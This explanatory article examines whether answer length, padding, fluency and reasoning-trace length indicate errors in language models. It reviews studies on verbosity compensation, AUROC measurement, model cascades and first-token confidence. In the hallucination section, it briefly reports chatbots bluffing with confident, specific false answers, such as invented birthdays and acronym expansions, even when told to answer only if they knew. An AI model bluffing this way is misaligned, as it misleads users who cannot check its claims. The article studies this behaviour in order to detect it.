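# Verbosity as a sign of unreliability in language models

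## What length, fluency and confidence can and cannot show

Verbosity is the use of more words than the content needs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are prone to it, and researchers have asked whether verbose answers are more likely to be wrong. The question matters most when users ask about something unfamiliar, such as the side effects of a rare drug or the inheritance law of another country. They can't check the answer, so they can judge it only by its length, fluency and apparent confidence. It is hard to know how well these features indicate whether the answer is true.

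People who call long answers unreliable may mean that long answers are wrong more often than short ones, that writing at length causes a model to make more mistakes, or that a reader can spot a wrong answer by its length. These claims need different evidence. If long answers are wrong more often only because hard questions draw long answers, asking for a shorter answer won't make the model more accurate. A difference in averages can also be real yet far too small to help a reader judge a single answer. Readers may also be inclined to trust an answer more because it is long.

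### How a model writes, and how it comes to invent

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that breaks off before the year. A model that fills in "1776" has reproduced a fact it learned in training. A model that didn't learn the fact can still complete the sentence fluently with a false year, since nothing in the basic procedure checks whether the year is correct.

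Language models can write grammatically even when they get facts wrong, because grammar follows regular patterns. Subject-verb agreement appears in millions of sentences, whereas a stranger's birthday may appear once or never and can't be predicted from other people's birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, made this contrast precise by relating writing to a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can be used for this task by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They proved that a pretrained model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. Good spelling is easy to sort from bad, but a model can't sort true birthdays from false ones if the training text never mentions them. In a simplified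 setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. Later training lowers such rates, but because fluency and factual knowledge are learned from different things, a model can still write well about facts it doesn't know.

A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. A confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in knowledge with a fluent, specific invention. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three answered wrongly. One offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another an investment fund and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, describes asking DeepSeek-V3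 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to pick tokens. For example, given identical instructions, a model sometimes named the right protein variant as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a neighbouring one. The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and misconceptions that a model repeats every time because they were in its training text. This narrower definition is practical because one can test for arbitrariness without knowing the truth.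 A blog post of the same title by OATML (2024), the Oxford group behind the paper, recommends asking the question about five times and checking whether the meaning of the answer changes, though a model that gives the same wrong birthday every time would pass this test.

### Length, padding, fluency and assertiveness

Suppose a user asks when a bridge in a small town opened. The true year is 1934, and the model's answer gives 1932.

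- **Response length** is the number of words or tokens in the answer the user sees. "The bridge opened in 1932, has three arches and replaced a ferry" is longer than "1932", and the extra words add information.
- **Padding** consists of words that a reader could cut without losing information. "You asked when the bridge opened. The year in which the bridge opened was 1932" is mostly padding.
- **Fluency** is how grammatical and easy to read the text is. "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932" is fluent; "bridge open for traffic at 1932" carries the same date and is not.
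- **Assertiveness** is how certain the wording sounds. "The bridge definitely opened in 1932" is assertive. A hedge, such as "perhaps" or "I am not sure", makes it less so.

Every one of these answers is wrong by two years.

Experiments can easily confuse length with padding, because it is easier to count tokens than to judge which ones are unnecessary. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) call a response verbose if and only if it could be compressed into fewer tokens with the same meaning, so length alone doesn't determine whether a response is verbose. In verbose answers that were not fully correct, they found repeated questions, lists of several candidate answers, vagueness, and needless detail or formatting. Vagueness doesn't fit their definition well. When a model answered a question about the size of a dataset with "It is very large", and the right answer was 3029,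 the problem was missing information more than extra words.

An assertive answer can also be shorter than a vague one. Kalai and colleagues observe in the 2025 paper that bluffs are often overconfident and specific. Their example of a bluff, "September 30", is shorter than the less specific "Sometime in autumn".

A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, and products often hide it from the user. A trace can run to thousands of tokens before a one-word reply, so applying a finding about traces to response length requires further evidence. Developers train a reward model on human or AI preferences to score answers, then use it to train other models. A reward model can acquire a length bias, which is a tendency to score longer answers higher than their quality warrants.

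### Measuring how well length sorts wrong from right

The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose we use length to predict which of five answers are wrong, treating longer answers as riskier. The wrong answers have 300, 200 and 120 tokens, and the right ones have 100 and 150. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer is longer in every pair except the one that matches 120 tokens with 150, so length orders five of the six pairs as expected, a score of about 0.83.

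That would be less useful to someone reading the answers than it sounds, because the AUROC describes an ordering and a reader has to choose a cutoff. A user who distrusts every answer over 130 tokens catches two of the three wrong answers, misses the third and rejects a correct one. For comparison, the method of Farquhar and colleagues samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. It reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model. Signals of that strength are good for screening answers in bulk but much less reliable for judging a single answer.

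An AUROC also depends on how the researchers marked the answers. Many studies have used automatic marking that counts the words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so a right answer inside a long sentence can score poorly and may be recorded as wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven marking methods on four datasets and four models. It showed that random marking errors only make the AUROC noisier and pull it toward 0.5, but that the result is skewed when both the errors and the signal being tested correlate with length. Length alone looked competitive with purpose-built methods under several of the word-matching and similarity scores, but it came last when another language model did the marking, which was the method that agreed best with human judgements of 450 answers. A high AUROC for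 length is therefore suspect until the marking method is known.

### Hard questions can cause both length and error

A difficult geometry problem takes more steps to write out than an easy one, and a model is more likely to get it wrong. Length and error therefore rise together, even though neither causes the other. This correlation should be strongest when the questions range from trivial ones to ones the model gets right only some of the time.

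*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested output length as a signal of unreliability in eight models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and found AUROCs from 0.838 to 0.929. The link does not seem to require special training in step-by-step reasoning, since models with that training averaged 0.872 and models without it 0.878. The paper attributes the link to the wide range of difficulty in these problems, which length tracks. Outside competition mathematics, the AUROC fell in all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220, roughly as one would expect if the signal depends on how a particular set of questions varies. A user with an unfamiliar question therefore has no reason to assume that length will be as informative as it was on MATH-500.

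Models also differ in how they respond to difficulty. *m2sv* (2026), a test in which models relate maps to street-level photographs, sorted its items into easy, medium and hard by how long people took over them. The reasoning traces of Google's Gemini 3 Pro grew longer with each level of difficulty, while two fine-tuned versions of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote short traces of nearly constant length at all three levels. A long trace from Gemini 3 Pro is therefore some sign that an item is hard, but the length of the small models' traces indicates almost nothing about difficulty.

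### Errors per answer and errors per claim

An answer with more claims has more chances to contain a false one. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is about 40% for 10 claims and 87% for 40. The risk is higher for the longer answer even though the model is equally reliable on each claim in both.

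Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested the independence assumption on biographies written by GPT-4o. A claim was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the correlation disappeared for claims further apart. The assumption is therefore fairly reasonable within one answer. It is less accurate across answers, because a model knows more about some people than others. When errors are concentrated in the answers about obscure people, fewer answers contain an error than the formula predicts.

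Longer answers make more claims, so they can contain more errors even when each claim is just as reliable. Factual precision, the share of an answer's factual claims that evidence supports, accounts for this. If precision stays level as answers grow, the extra errors come only from the larger number of claims. If it falls, the added claims are less likely to be supported than the earlier ones.

The two ways of counting can give quite different pictures of the same models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer. An earlier chart from OpenAI, drawn from ordinary ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched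 on, gives both counts for four models:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with at least one major wrong claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 and GPT-4o were about equally accurate per claim. o3 made more correct claims per answer, but slightly more of its answers contained a major error. The thinking version of GPT-5 also made more correct claims per answer than the main version, and far fewer of its answers contained a major error. An answer with more claims has more chances to include an error, but a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs this.

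The best way to count errors depends on how the answer will be used. Someone who wants one date from a long biography should care about the error rate per claim, while someone who will follow a whole treatment plan should care whether it contains any mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the stricter measure, the share of answers with any error.

A longer answer also has more chances to be right. This can raise its score on HealthBench, a test that awards medical answers points for meeting listed criteria. OpenAI now subtracts points for length beyond 2,000 characters. On the version for clinicians, the penalty is 1.47 points out of 100 for every further 500 characters. The same long answer can therefore score higher or lower depending on the scoring rule, with no change in how reliable its claims are.

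### Comparing answers, questions and models

Comparing several answers from one model to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. If the answers just happen to differ in length, though, the comparison cannot show whether length causes error, because an answer may be long as a result of having gone wrong. Researchers can test this by setting the length themselves, as Zhao and colleagues did when they asked GPT-4o for the same biographies at lengths from 100 to 500 words.

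When the comparison is between different questions, their difficulty also affects the result. *U-Space* (2026) pooled results from three models on four benchmarks and found that the median reasoning trace behind a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median behind a right one. The lengths of the two groups still overlapped heavily, and the paper concludes that length is useful in aggregate but insufficient as an estimate for a single example.

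When different models are compared, answer length also reflects each model's habits. Some models write at length whatever the question, which produced a second hump in the pooled trivia data in *U-Space*. Pooling can even reverse a pattern. For example, one model might get 90 of 100 questions right, averaging 380 tokens when right and 450 when wrong, while a weaker, terser model gets 60 of 100 right, averaging 90 tokens when right and 120 when wrong. Each model's wrong answers are longer than its right ones, but in the pooled data right answers average 264 tokens and wrong ones 186, because most of the long answers come from the better model.

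Length does not consistently track scores among real models either. On the clinicians' version of HealthBench, before any adjustment for length, GPT-5.1 scored 48.0 with answers averaging 4,863 characters, while GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with answers averaging 3,185. However, GPT-5.5 wrote more than GPT-5.4 and scored higher. Length is also hard to compare across languages, because the same content can take many more tokens in one language than in another, and a model's habits and knowledge may both change with the language of the question.

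## Short factual questions that get padded answers

Padding is easiest to recognise when the right answer is only a word or two long. If the question is who wrote a novel, everything after the author's name is extra. Zhang and colleagues based their 2024 study on questions like this. They looked for "verbosity compensation", their term for when a model pads its answer despite instructions to be concise. They named it by comparison with people, who tend to hesitate and talk around a question when they are unsure of the answer. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now far behind the best, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But few later studies have tested so directly whether padded answers to short questions are more often wrong.

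### The experiment

The study covered 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. In four of its five datasets, the questions are about a text supplied in the prompt. Qasper uses research papers on language processing, LongBench requires the model to combine facts from its documents, and NarrativeQA uses whole books and film scripts. NQ30 puts the passage with the answer in the middle of 30 documents, where models tend to overlook it. The fifth dataset, MMLU, consists of exam questions. Its multiple-choice options served only as hints, and the model had to write the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues chose hard datasets because a model that is nearly always right gives few uncertain answers to study.

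The study used only questions whose reference answer was one to three words long, up to 500 per dataset. Its prompt called for a single phrase of three words, with no explanation or repetition of the question. Any answer longer than three tokens counted as verbose.

By this rule, every model gave some verbose answers on every dataset. Llama 3 70B was verbose least often, in 13.62% of answers on average, while Claude 3 Haiku averaged 46.07%. GPT-4o averaged 29.39% over the five datasets, with rates of 15.00% on MMLU and 50.40% on NarrativeQA. The 50.40% that the abstract reports for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's NarrativeQA rate.

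### Five types of padding

Zhang and colleagues read the verbose answers from six pairings of model and dataset, excluding answers that fully matched the reference, and sorted the rest into five types.

| Type | Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
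| Enumeration | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Needless detail | Which NFL player has the record for the 40-yard dash? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
| Needless formatting | What types of activities occur in [a place in the story]? | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore" |

The mix of verbosity types varied widely, even within one model. Repeating the question accounted for 67.86% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's classified answers on MMLU, but its most common type on Qasper was enumeration, at 47.62%. Enumeration is the easiest type to connect with uncertainty, since three guesses are more likely to include the right answer than one. The formatting example has only two words, and it seems to have exceeded the limit because each quotation mark counted as a token.

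All five examples are wrong because fully correct answers were excluded from the sorting. The types therefore describe wrong padded answers and don't show how often a right answer repeats the question or adds a detail.

### The gap between concise and verbose answers

The study scored answers by recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "BBC and CNN", the answer "BBC" has a recall of one third. The gap, written Δ, is a difference between two averages:

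$$\Delta = \text{mean recall of concise answers} - \text{mean recall of verbose answers}$$

On Qasper, Llama 3 70B's concise answers had an average recall of 55.79, compared with 28.19 for its verbose ones. This difference of about 27.6 points is the largest in the study. Recall favours long answers, because extra words can raise the score by matching the reference but can't lower it. The lower recall of the verbose answers is therefore stronger evidence that they are less reliable.

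Even this gap would not help a reader much. Only 13.84% of the model's answers on Qasper were verbose, and the concise ones still missed 44% of the reference words on average. By these figures, concise answers accounted for nearly four fifths of all the missing recall, so a reader who checked only the verbose answers would have overlooked most of it.

Across all 14 models and five datasets, the average gap between concise and verbose answers was 12.07 points. It was largest on Qasper, at 20.34, and between 8.65 and 12.69 on the other four. Verbose answers did better in 7 of the 70 model-dataset combinations. On LongBench, Claude 3 Haiku's verbose answers averaged 58.01, against 48.86 for its concise ones. Nearly half of its answers there were verbose, so a few odd cases can't explain the reversal. Gemini 1.5 Flash's verbose answers also scored higher on NarrativeQA, at 45.48 against 36.05.

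Zhang and colleagues also found that verbose responses scored lower on tasks that call for longer answers. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to work through 100 MMLU questions in steps of fewer than 10 tokens, recall was 80.95 for responses that kept to the limit and 56.41 for those in which any step exceeded it. On a trip-planning task with a similar limit on each step, Llama 3 70B scored 21.81 when concise and 4.87 when verbose.

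### Why an unsure model might begin with a safe word

Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation based on the first token of the answer. A model that knows the answer gives most of the probability to the token that begins it. For example, when Llama 3 8B was asked how many people were in a user survey, it gave "34" a probability of 98% and correctly answered "34,432 users". When the model is unsure, it spreads the probability over several tokens and no informative token stands out, so a common, uninformative word can come first. Such a word is rarely a complete answer, and the model has to keep writing.

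Their clearest example is a question about the average sentence length in a dataset, for which the reference answer is 15.5. The most likely first token was "Average", at 48%, followed by a quotation mark at 29%, "15" at 18% and "9" at 3%. The model wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". Starting with "Average" delayed the choice of a number and required a longer phrase.

The same figures could also mean that the model knew the answer but was unsure how to phrase it. Most of the spread is between ways of starting the phrase, such as a capitalised word or a quotation mark. Among the tokens that begin a number, "15", which starts the right answer, was about five times as likely as "9". The published probabilities cover only six answers from one model on one dataset, so they illustrate the mechanism without establishing it.

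In four models, three open and one closed, measured uncertainty rose with the length of the answer, sharply at around three tokens. The measure was perplexity for the open models, which is higher when a model gave its own words lower probabilities, and disagreement among several sampled answers for the closed one. Part of the rise may be an artefact of such measures. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) presents a length-invariant method that improved even on scores nominally adjusted for length, which suggests that the usual adjustment is incomplete.

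In another test, Zhang and colleagues cut Llama 3 8B's verbose answers on Qasper after the fourth token, and recall fell only from 44.93% to 43.13%. If the right answer was not in the first few words, the model seldom reached it later. This fits the idea that the extra words are a symptom of a problem that is there from the start. The test can't rule out that the extra words also do harm, because recall ignores any false words that follow the right ones.

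### Passing verbose answers to a stronger model

If verbosity indicates uncertainty, a system can use it to decide when to switch to a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues tested a cascade in which a weak, cheap model answers first. The system keeps the answer if it is concise, and otherwise discards it and puts the question to a stronger model.

On Qasper, Mistral 7B gave verbose answers 63.81% of the time and GPT-4o 31.79%. The cascade from Mistral to GPT-4o gave them 16.60% of the time. (The 16.16% in the abstract is the average over all five datasets.) A drop like this is almost guaranteed, because the cascade discards Mistral's verbose answers and sends those questions to GPT-4o, which may answer concisely.

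For a given cost, sending the stronger model the questions that the weaker model answered verbosely gave higher accuracy than choosing questions at random. With Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, it also did better than sending the questions whose answers had the highest perplexity. With Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using both models gave higher scores than using either alone.

However, these were F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, measured here as the share of the answer's words that match the reference. If the reference is "15.5", the answer "15.5" has an F1 of 1. The answer "Average sentence length: 15.5 words" is just as correct, but only one of its five words matches, so its F1 is 0.33. Replacing verbose answers with concise ones therefore raises F1 even when no fact changes, and it is unclear how much of the improvement was in accuracy.

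### Other explanations for the gap

Each model's concise and verbose answers were to different questions, so the gap could arise because models pad more and make more errors on hard questions. The cascade results give this some support. If two models padded independently, the rate at which the cascade ended in a verbose answer would be the product of their separate rates. On NQ30, Gemma 2 9B was verbose 27.07% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 11.95%, which would give 3.2%, but the actual rate was 8.29%. The actual rate was above the product in 13 of the 15 combinations of cascade and dataset, so the models tended to pad on the same questions.

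In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tried to control for question difficulty by pooling all 14 models' answers to the same questions. Gaps of 6.10 to 16.22 points remained between the verbose and concise groups. But pooling doesn't hold difficulty constant, because most answers to a hard question can still fall in the verbose group and most answers to an easy one in the concise group. A better test would sample one model many times on a single question and compare its padded answers with its concise ones.

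The length of the source texts may also have contributed. NarrativeQA's books and scripts average 70,340 words, and the researchers cut each text to fit the model. A model with room for about 8,000 tokens received roughly a tenth of an average text, so it often had to answer without the relevant passage. On NarrativeQA and LongBench, the gap relative to overall recall tended to be smaller in models that could take in more text (correlations of -0.61 and -0.53). There was almost no correlation on MMLU and NQ30, where the texts are shorter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models alone will not remove the gap, but missing passages could explain the same pattern.

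Verbosity in this experiment was also a failure to follow an explicit instruction. A model that loses track of a three-word limit after a 9,000-word prompt may have lost track of the documents too. In ordinary use there is no such limit, and a long answer need not be a lapse of any kind. (How accuracy changes when users ask for brevity is a separate question, taken up later.)

Every reference answer had at most three words, so fully right answers could be short, but nothing limited the length of wrong ones. If the reference is "Dracula" and the model answers "The Count of Monte Cristo", the answer is wrong and counts as verbose under the cut-off, even though it contains no padding. Some of the gap could come from wrong answers that have longer names.

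The published version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025), addresses this last problem. It replaced the three-token rule with a judgement by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 answers. It also dropped the three-word limit from the prompt and used 600 questions from each dataset. The average gap fell to about 8.5 points, and the number of reversals rose to nine. Llama 3 70B on Qasper still had a large gap, 52.86 against 28.74. The judging, the prompt and the questions all changed, so we can't tell which change reduced the average gap.

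The new method may have made the judge more likely to call wrong answers verbose. The judge saw the reference answer, and the paper defines verbosity as having redundant tokens compared with it. None of the words in a completely wrong answer are in the reference, so they could all count as redundant. The paper's table of how often each model was verbose is also identical to the 2024 one, so its rates can't be based on the new definition.

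### First-token confidence and length

More recent work measures the first token directly. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions in as few words as possible. They skipped opening punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", which removes some of the variation in phrasing that complicates the earlier examples. They then took the 100 likeliest tokens at the first position with real content and calculated

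$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each token, rescaled so that the 100 add up to 1. The entropy $H$ is 0 when one token has all the probability, which gives a confidence of 1. If two tokens share it equally, the confidence is 0.85, and if all 100 do, it is 0.

This number separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.820 on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. Sampling ten more answers and counting how many matched the first in meaning gave 0.793 and required about 11 times as much generation. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.700. The advantage over sampling was statistically reliable in only three of six tests, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as roughly matched. They add that the signal will miss errors the model is confident about.

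They also checked whether the signal was just a stand-in for length. Less confident answers tended to be longer, but the correlation between confidence and length was weak, ranging from -0.11 to -0.25. After they controlled for whether the answer was right, it ranged from -0.02 to -0.04 on PopQA, which was hard for these models, and from -0.05 to -0.18 on the easier TriviaQA.

The link is weak, though it runs in the direction that Zhang and colleagues' mechanism predicts. The drop after controlling for correctness is harder to interpret. If uncertainty causes both the error and the extra words, this adjustment removes part of the link being tested, so the near-zero figures on PopQA don't refute the mechanism. The unadjusted figures alone show that length is a poor substitute for first-token confidence. Still, the models date from 2024, and their answers were all very short, which leaves little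 variation in length to correlate with anything.

### Padding in newer models

No one appears to have directly repeated the 2024 experiment on models from 2026, but several studies address parts of it. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured how many characters 76 models added to the shortest sufficient answer when not asked to be brief. They didn't score correctness on the 126 factual questions because the questions were so easy. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered just "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added its diameter and other facts, all correct. The median excess on the factual questions was 8.5 characters for GPT-5, 49.5 for GPT-5.2 and 153.5 for Grok 4 Fast. Models can add this much padding even when they know the answer, so a user who took it as a warning would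 distrust many correct answers.

Withholding information does seem to lengthen answers. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) compared models' answers to complete questions with their answers to the same questions revealed over several turns. Answers to complete questions averaged 18 characters, while first attempts at partly revealed text questions averaged 86. Unlike the 2024 study, this comparison used the same questions in both conditions, but a missing part of the question is not the same as a gap in the model's knowledge. Length was a poor guide to which attempt to trust, since tenth attempts averaged 57 characters but were right 26% of the time, against 34% for first attempts.

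The closest test in recent models found almost no link between an answer's length and its correctness. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Right answers had a median of 280 tokens and wrong ones 256. When the models also received a report of relevant medical evidence, the medians were 660 and 668. As a sign of error, length would have an AUROC of about 0.48 without the report and 0.50 with it. These figures pool all 34 models, so they could hide a link within some of them, and the models were not told to be brief. *HalluCXR*, a 2026 test on chest X-rays, also found length uninformative for narrow questions with short answers (AUROC 0.449).

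## Reasoning traces that grow when the model is failing

Reasoning traces can vary in length much more than answers to short factual questions. The same model may write a few hundred tokens for one question and more than 10,000 for another. Several studies have found that traces tend to be longer when the final answer is wrong. The pattern also appears among repeated attempts at a single problem, where differences in difficulty can't explain it.

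### Repeated attempts at one problem

In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem from two small models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that writes its working as part of the answer, attempted AMC23, a set of American competition problems. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model, attempted the harder AIME25. For both models, longer responses were less often correct, across the whole problem set and among responses to the same problem.

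Wang and colleagues read responses of different lengths to the same problem and found that the long ones usually contained an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong method or overanalysing the problem's assumptions. They then cut wrong responses off after the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% and had the model continue from there. For most of these responses, continuing from the 20% mark was already much less likely to reach the right answer than starting again from scratch. The extra length therefore seems to come after the mistake, as the model keeps writing without recovering from it.

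*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a wider range of models. The researchers collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-oss 120B, on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. They subtracted each question's average length and score, leaving only differences between attempts at the same question. In most models, shorter traces were more likely to reach the right answer. This link was clearest on the harder mathematics problems. On easier ones, a few DeepSeek models sometimes did better with longer traces.

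In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that errors became more common as responses grew longer across six sets of mathematics problems, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. The effect was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, than in models trained to imitate worked solutions. Responses that hit the token limit contribute to this link because they are long and usually have no final answer, but the trend persisted among responses that finished well short of the limit. The counts combined different problems, so some of the effect probably arises because harder problems lead to both longer responses and more errors.

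In *U-Space*'s pooled data, the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. *U-Space* also tested trace length as a signal of wrong answers within each of its three models. The AUROC was between 0.677 and 0.701, which is well above chance but reflects the heavy overlap in length between right and wrong traces. The three models are mid-sized open models from 2025 and 2026, and none of the studies in this section covers the strongest models of late 2026.

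### Trace length compared with stated confidence

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025; also at an ICML workshop in 2026) makes the fullest case for using trace length as a warning. It compares trace length with the obvious alternative of asking the model how confident it is.

They tested six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, all made by further training models from the Qwen2.5 family. All six had learned, directly or through a parent model, from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, so they may share some of its tendencies. The test used 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which covered trivia, science, medical diagnosis, graduate-level exam questions and predictions of people's income from census data. Eight datasets were multiple choice, and the other two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, required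 a short answer.

The researchers asked for confidence in three ways: as a phrase such as "Highly Likely", as a number from 0 to 100, and through a prompt that asked for five candidate answers. Averaged over datasets and prompts, the AUROC of trace length came within about 0.02 to 0.03 of that of stated confidence. For OpenThinker2, one of the larger models, length almost always did better than stated confidence. Its AUROC averaged 0.728 and ranged from 0.616 on the exam questions of SuperGPQA to 0.810 on TriviaQA. Length was a poor signal in the Qwen2.5 models without reasoning training, averaging 0.558 in the 7-billion-parameter version.

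Trace length worked about as well when the prompt didn't mention confidence, so anyone who can see the trace can use this signal without changing the prompt. Devic and colleagues also combined trace length with stated confidence by rescaling both to have the same mean and spread, then adding them. For the four larger models, the sum beat either measure alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

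Part of that gain may arise because stated confidence is coarse. The model Skywork-OR1 gave its confidence only in multiples of five, with 85 and 95 especially common. Many answers therefore had the same stated confidence, and length could rank them.

### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues attribute much of the signal to "forking" tokens, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". A model tends to write these when its probability is spread over many possible next tokens.

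For each dataset, the researchers found the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy when the model chose them, then counted how often those tokens appeared in each trace. In two of the reasoning models, this count closely tracked trace length, with a median rank correlation above 0.8 across the datasets. In OpenThinker2, the count had an average AUROC of 0.738, slightly above the 0.728 for length. Adding the two together gave 0.739, so they carried almost the same information.

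Counting a single word did nearly as well, scoring 0.724 on average with the best token for each dataset. That token was "maybe" on seven of the ten datasets. But the researchers chose each token after seeing which answers were right, so a user who had to choose one in advance should expect a lower score.

### Controls for difficulty and training

To test whether trace length reflects only question difficulty, Devic and colleagues ran OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics questions that a language model had already rated for difficulty. Correct answers had longer traces on harder questions, but length still separated correct from incorrect answers better than chance among questions with the same rating. This control is fairly loose, since two questions with the same rating can differ greatly in difficulty for a particular model. The comparisons of repeated attempts at one problem are stronger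 evidence that length reflects more than difficulty.

Another possible cause is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method with a scoring flaw that can favour long wrong answers. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a version without the flaw. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the link between length and errors can arise without the flaw. This test also avoids the worry about shared habits, because neither model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

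However, these gains are small and uneven. With Dr. GRPO, the score rose from 0.538 to 0.683 on TriviaQA and from 0.434 to 0.516 on NonambigQA. These two datasets, the only ones without multiple-choice options, account for more than two thirds of the total improvement. Stated confidence became less informative under both methods, even though it was more informative in five of the six ready-made reasoning models than in the Qwen2.5 models.

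### A challenge from open-ended mathematics

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training changes how length relates to accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, by Asaad Althoubi, disputes how far this generalises. Althoubi ran eight models eight times on each of 1,171 problems, giving 74,944 responses. Two Qwen3 models count as four of the eight because each ran with its reasoning mode on and off, which allows a comparison with the same weights. The others were two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning training.

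The main evidence is that reasoning and non-reasoning models had nearly equal average AUROCs on MATH-500, where Gemma-3-27B had the highest individual score, 0.929. Althoubi predicted in writing before the analysis that reasoning models would show the stronger link, and reported that the prediction failed, so the result is less likely to reflect a choice made after seeing the data.

The equal averages hide a small difference. With the weights held fixed, turning reasoning on raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.868 for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.854 to 0.865 for the larger one. The Gemma models' high scores evened out the averages, and they also show that length can be a strong signal without any reasoning training.

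Althoubi also argues that counts of hedges work mainly because longer traces contain more of them. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, after a statistical correction for length. The correction may not be entirely reliable, because it moved Gemma-3-12B's score from 0.467 to 0.148, and a score with no remaining signal should be near 0.5. But simply dividing the number of hedges by the length of the response also lowered Qwen3-8B's score, to 0.611.

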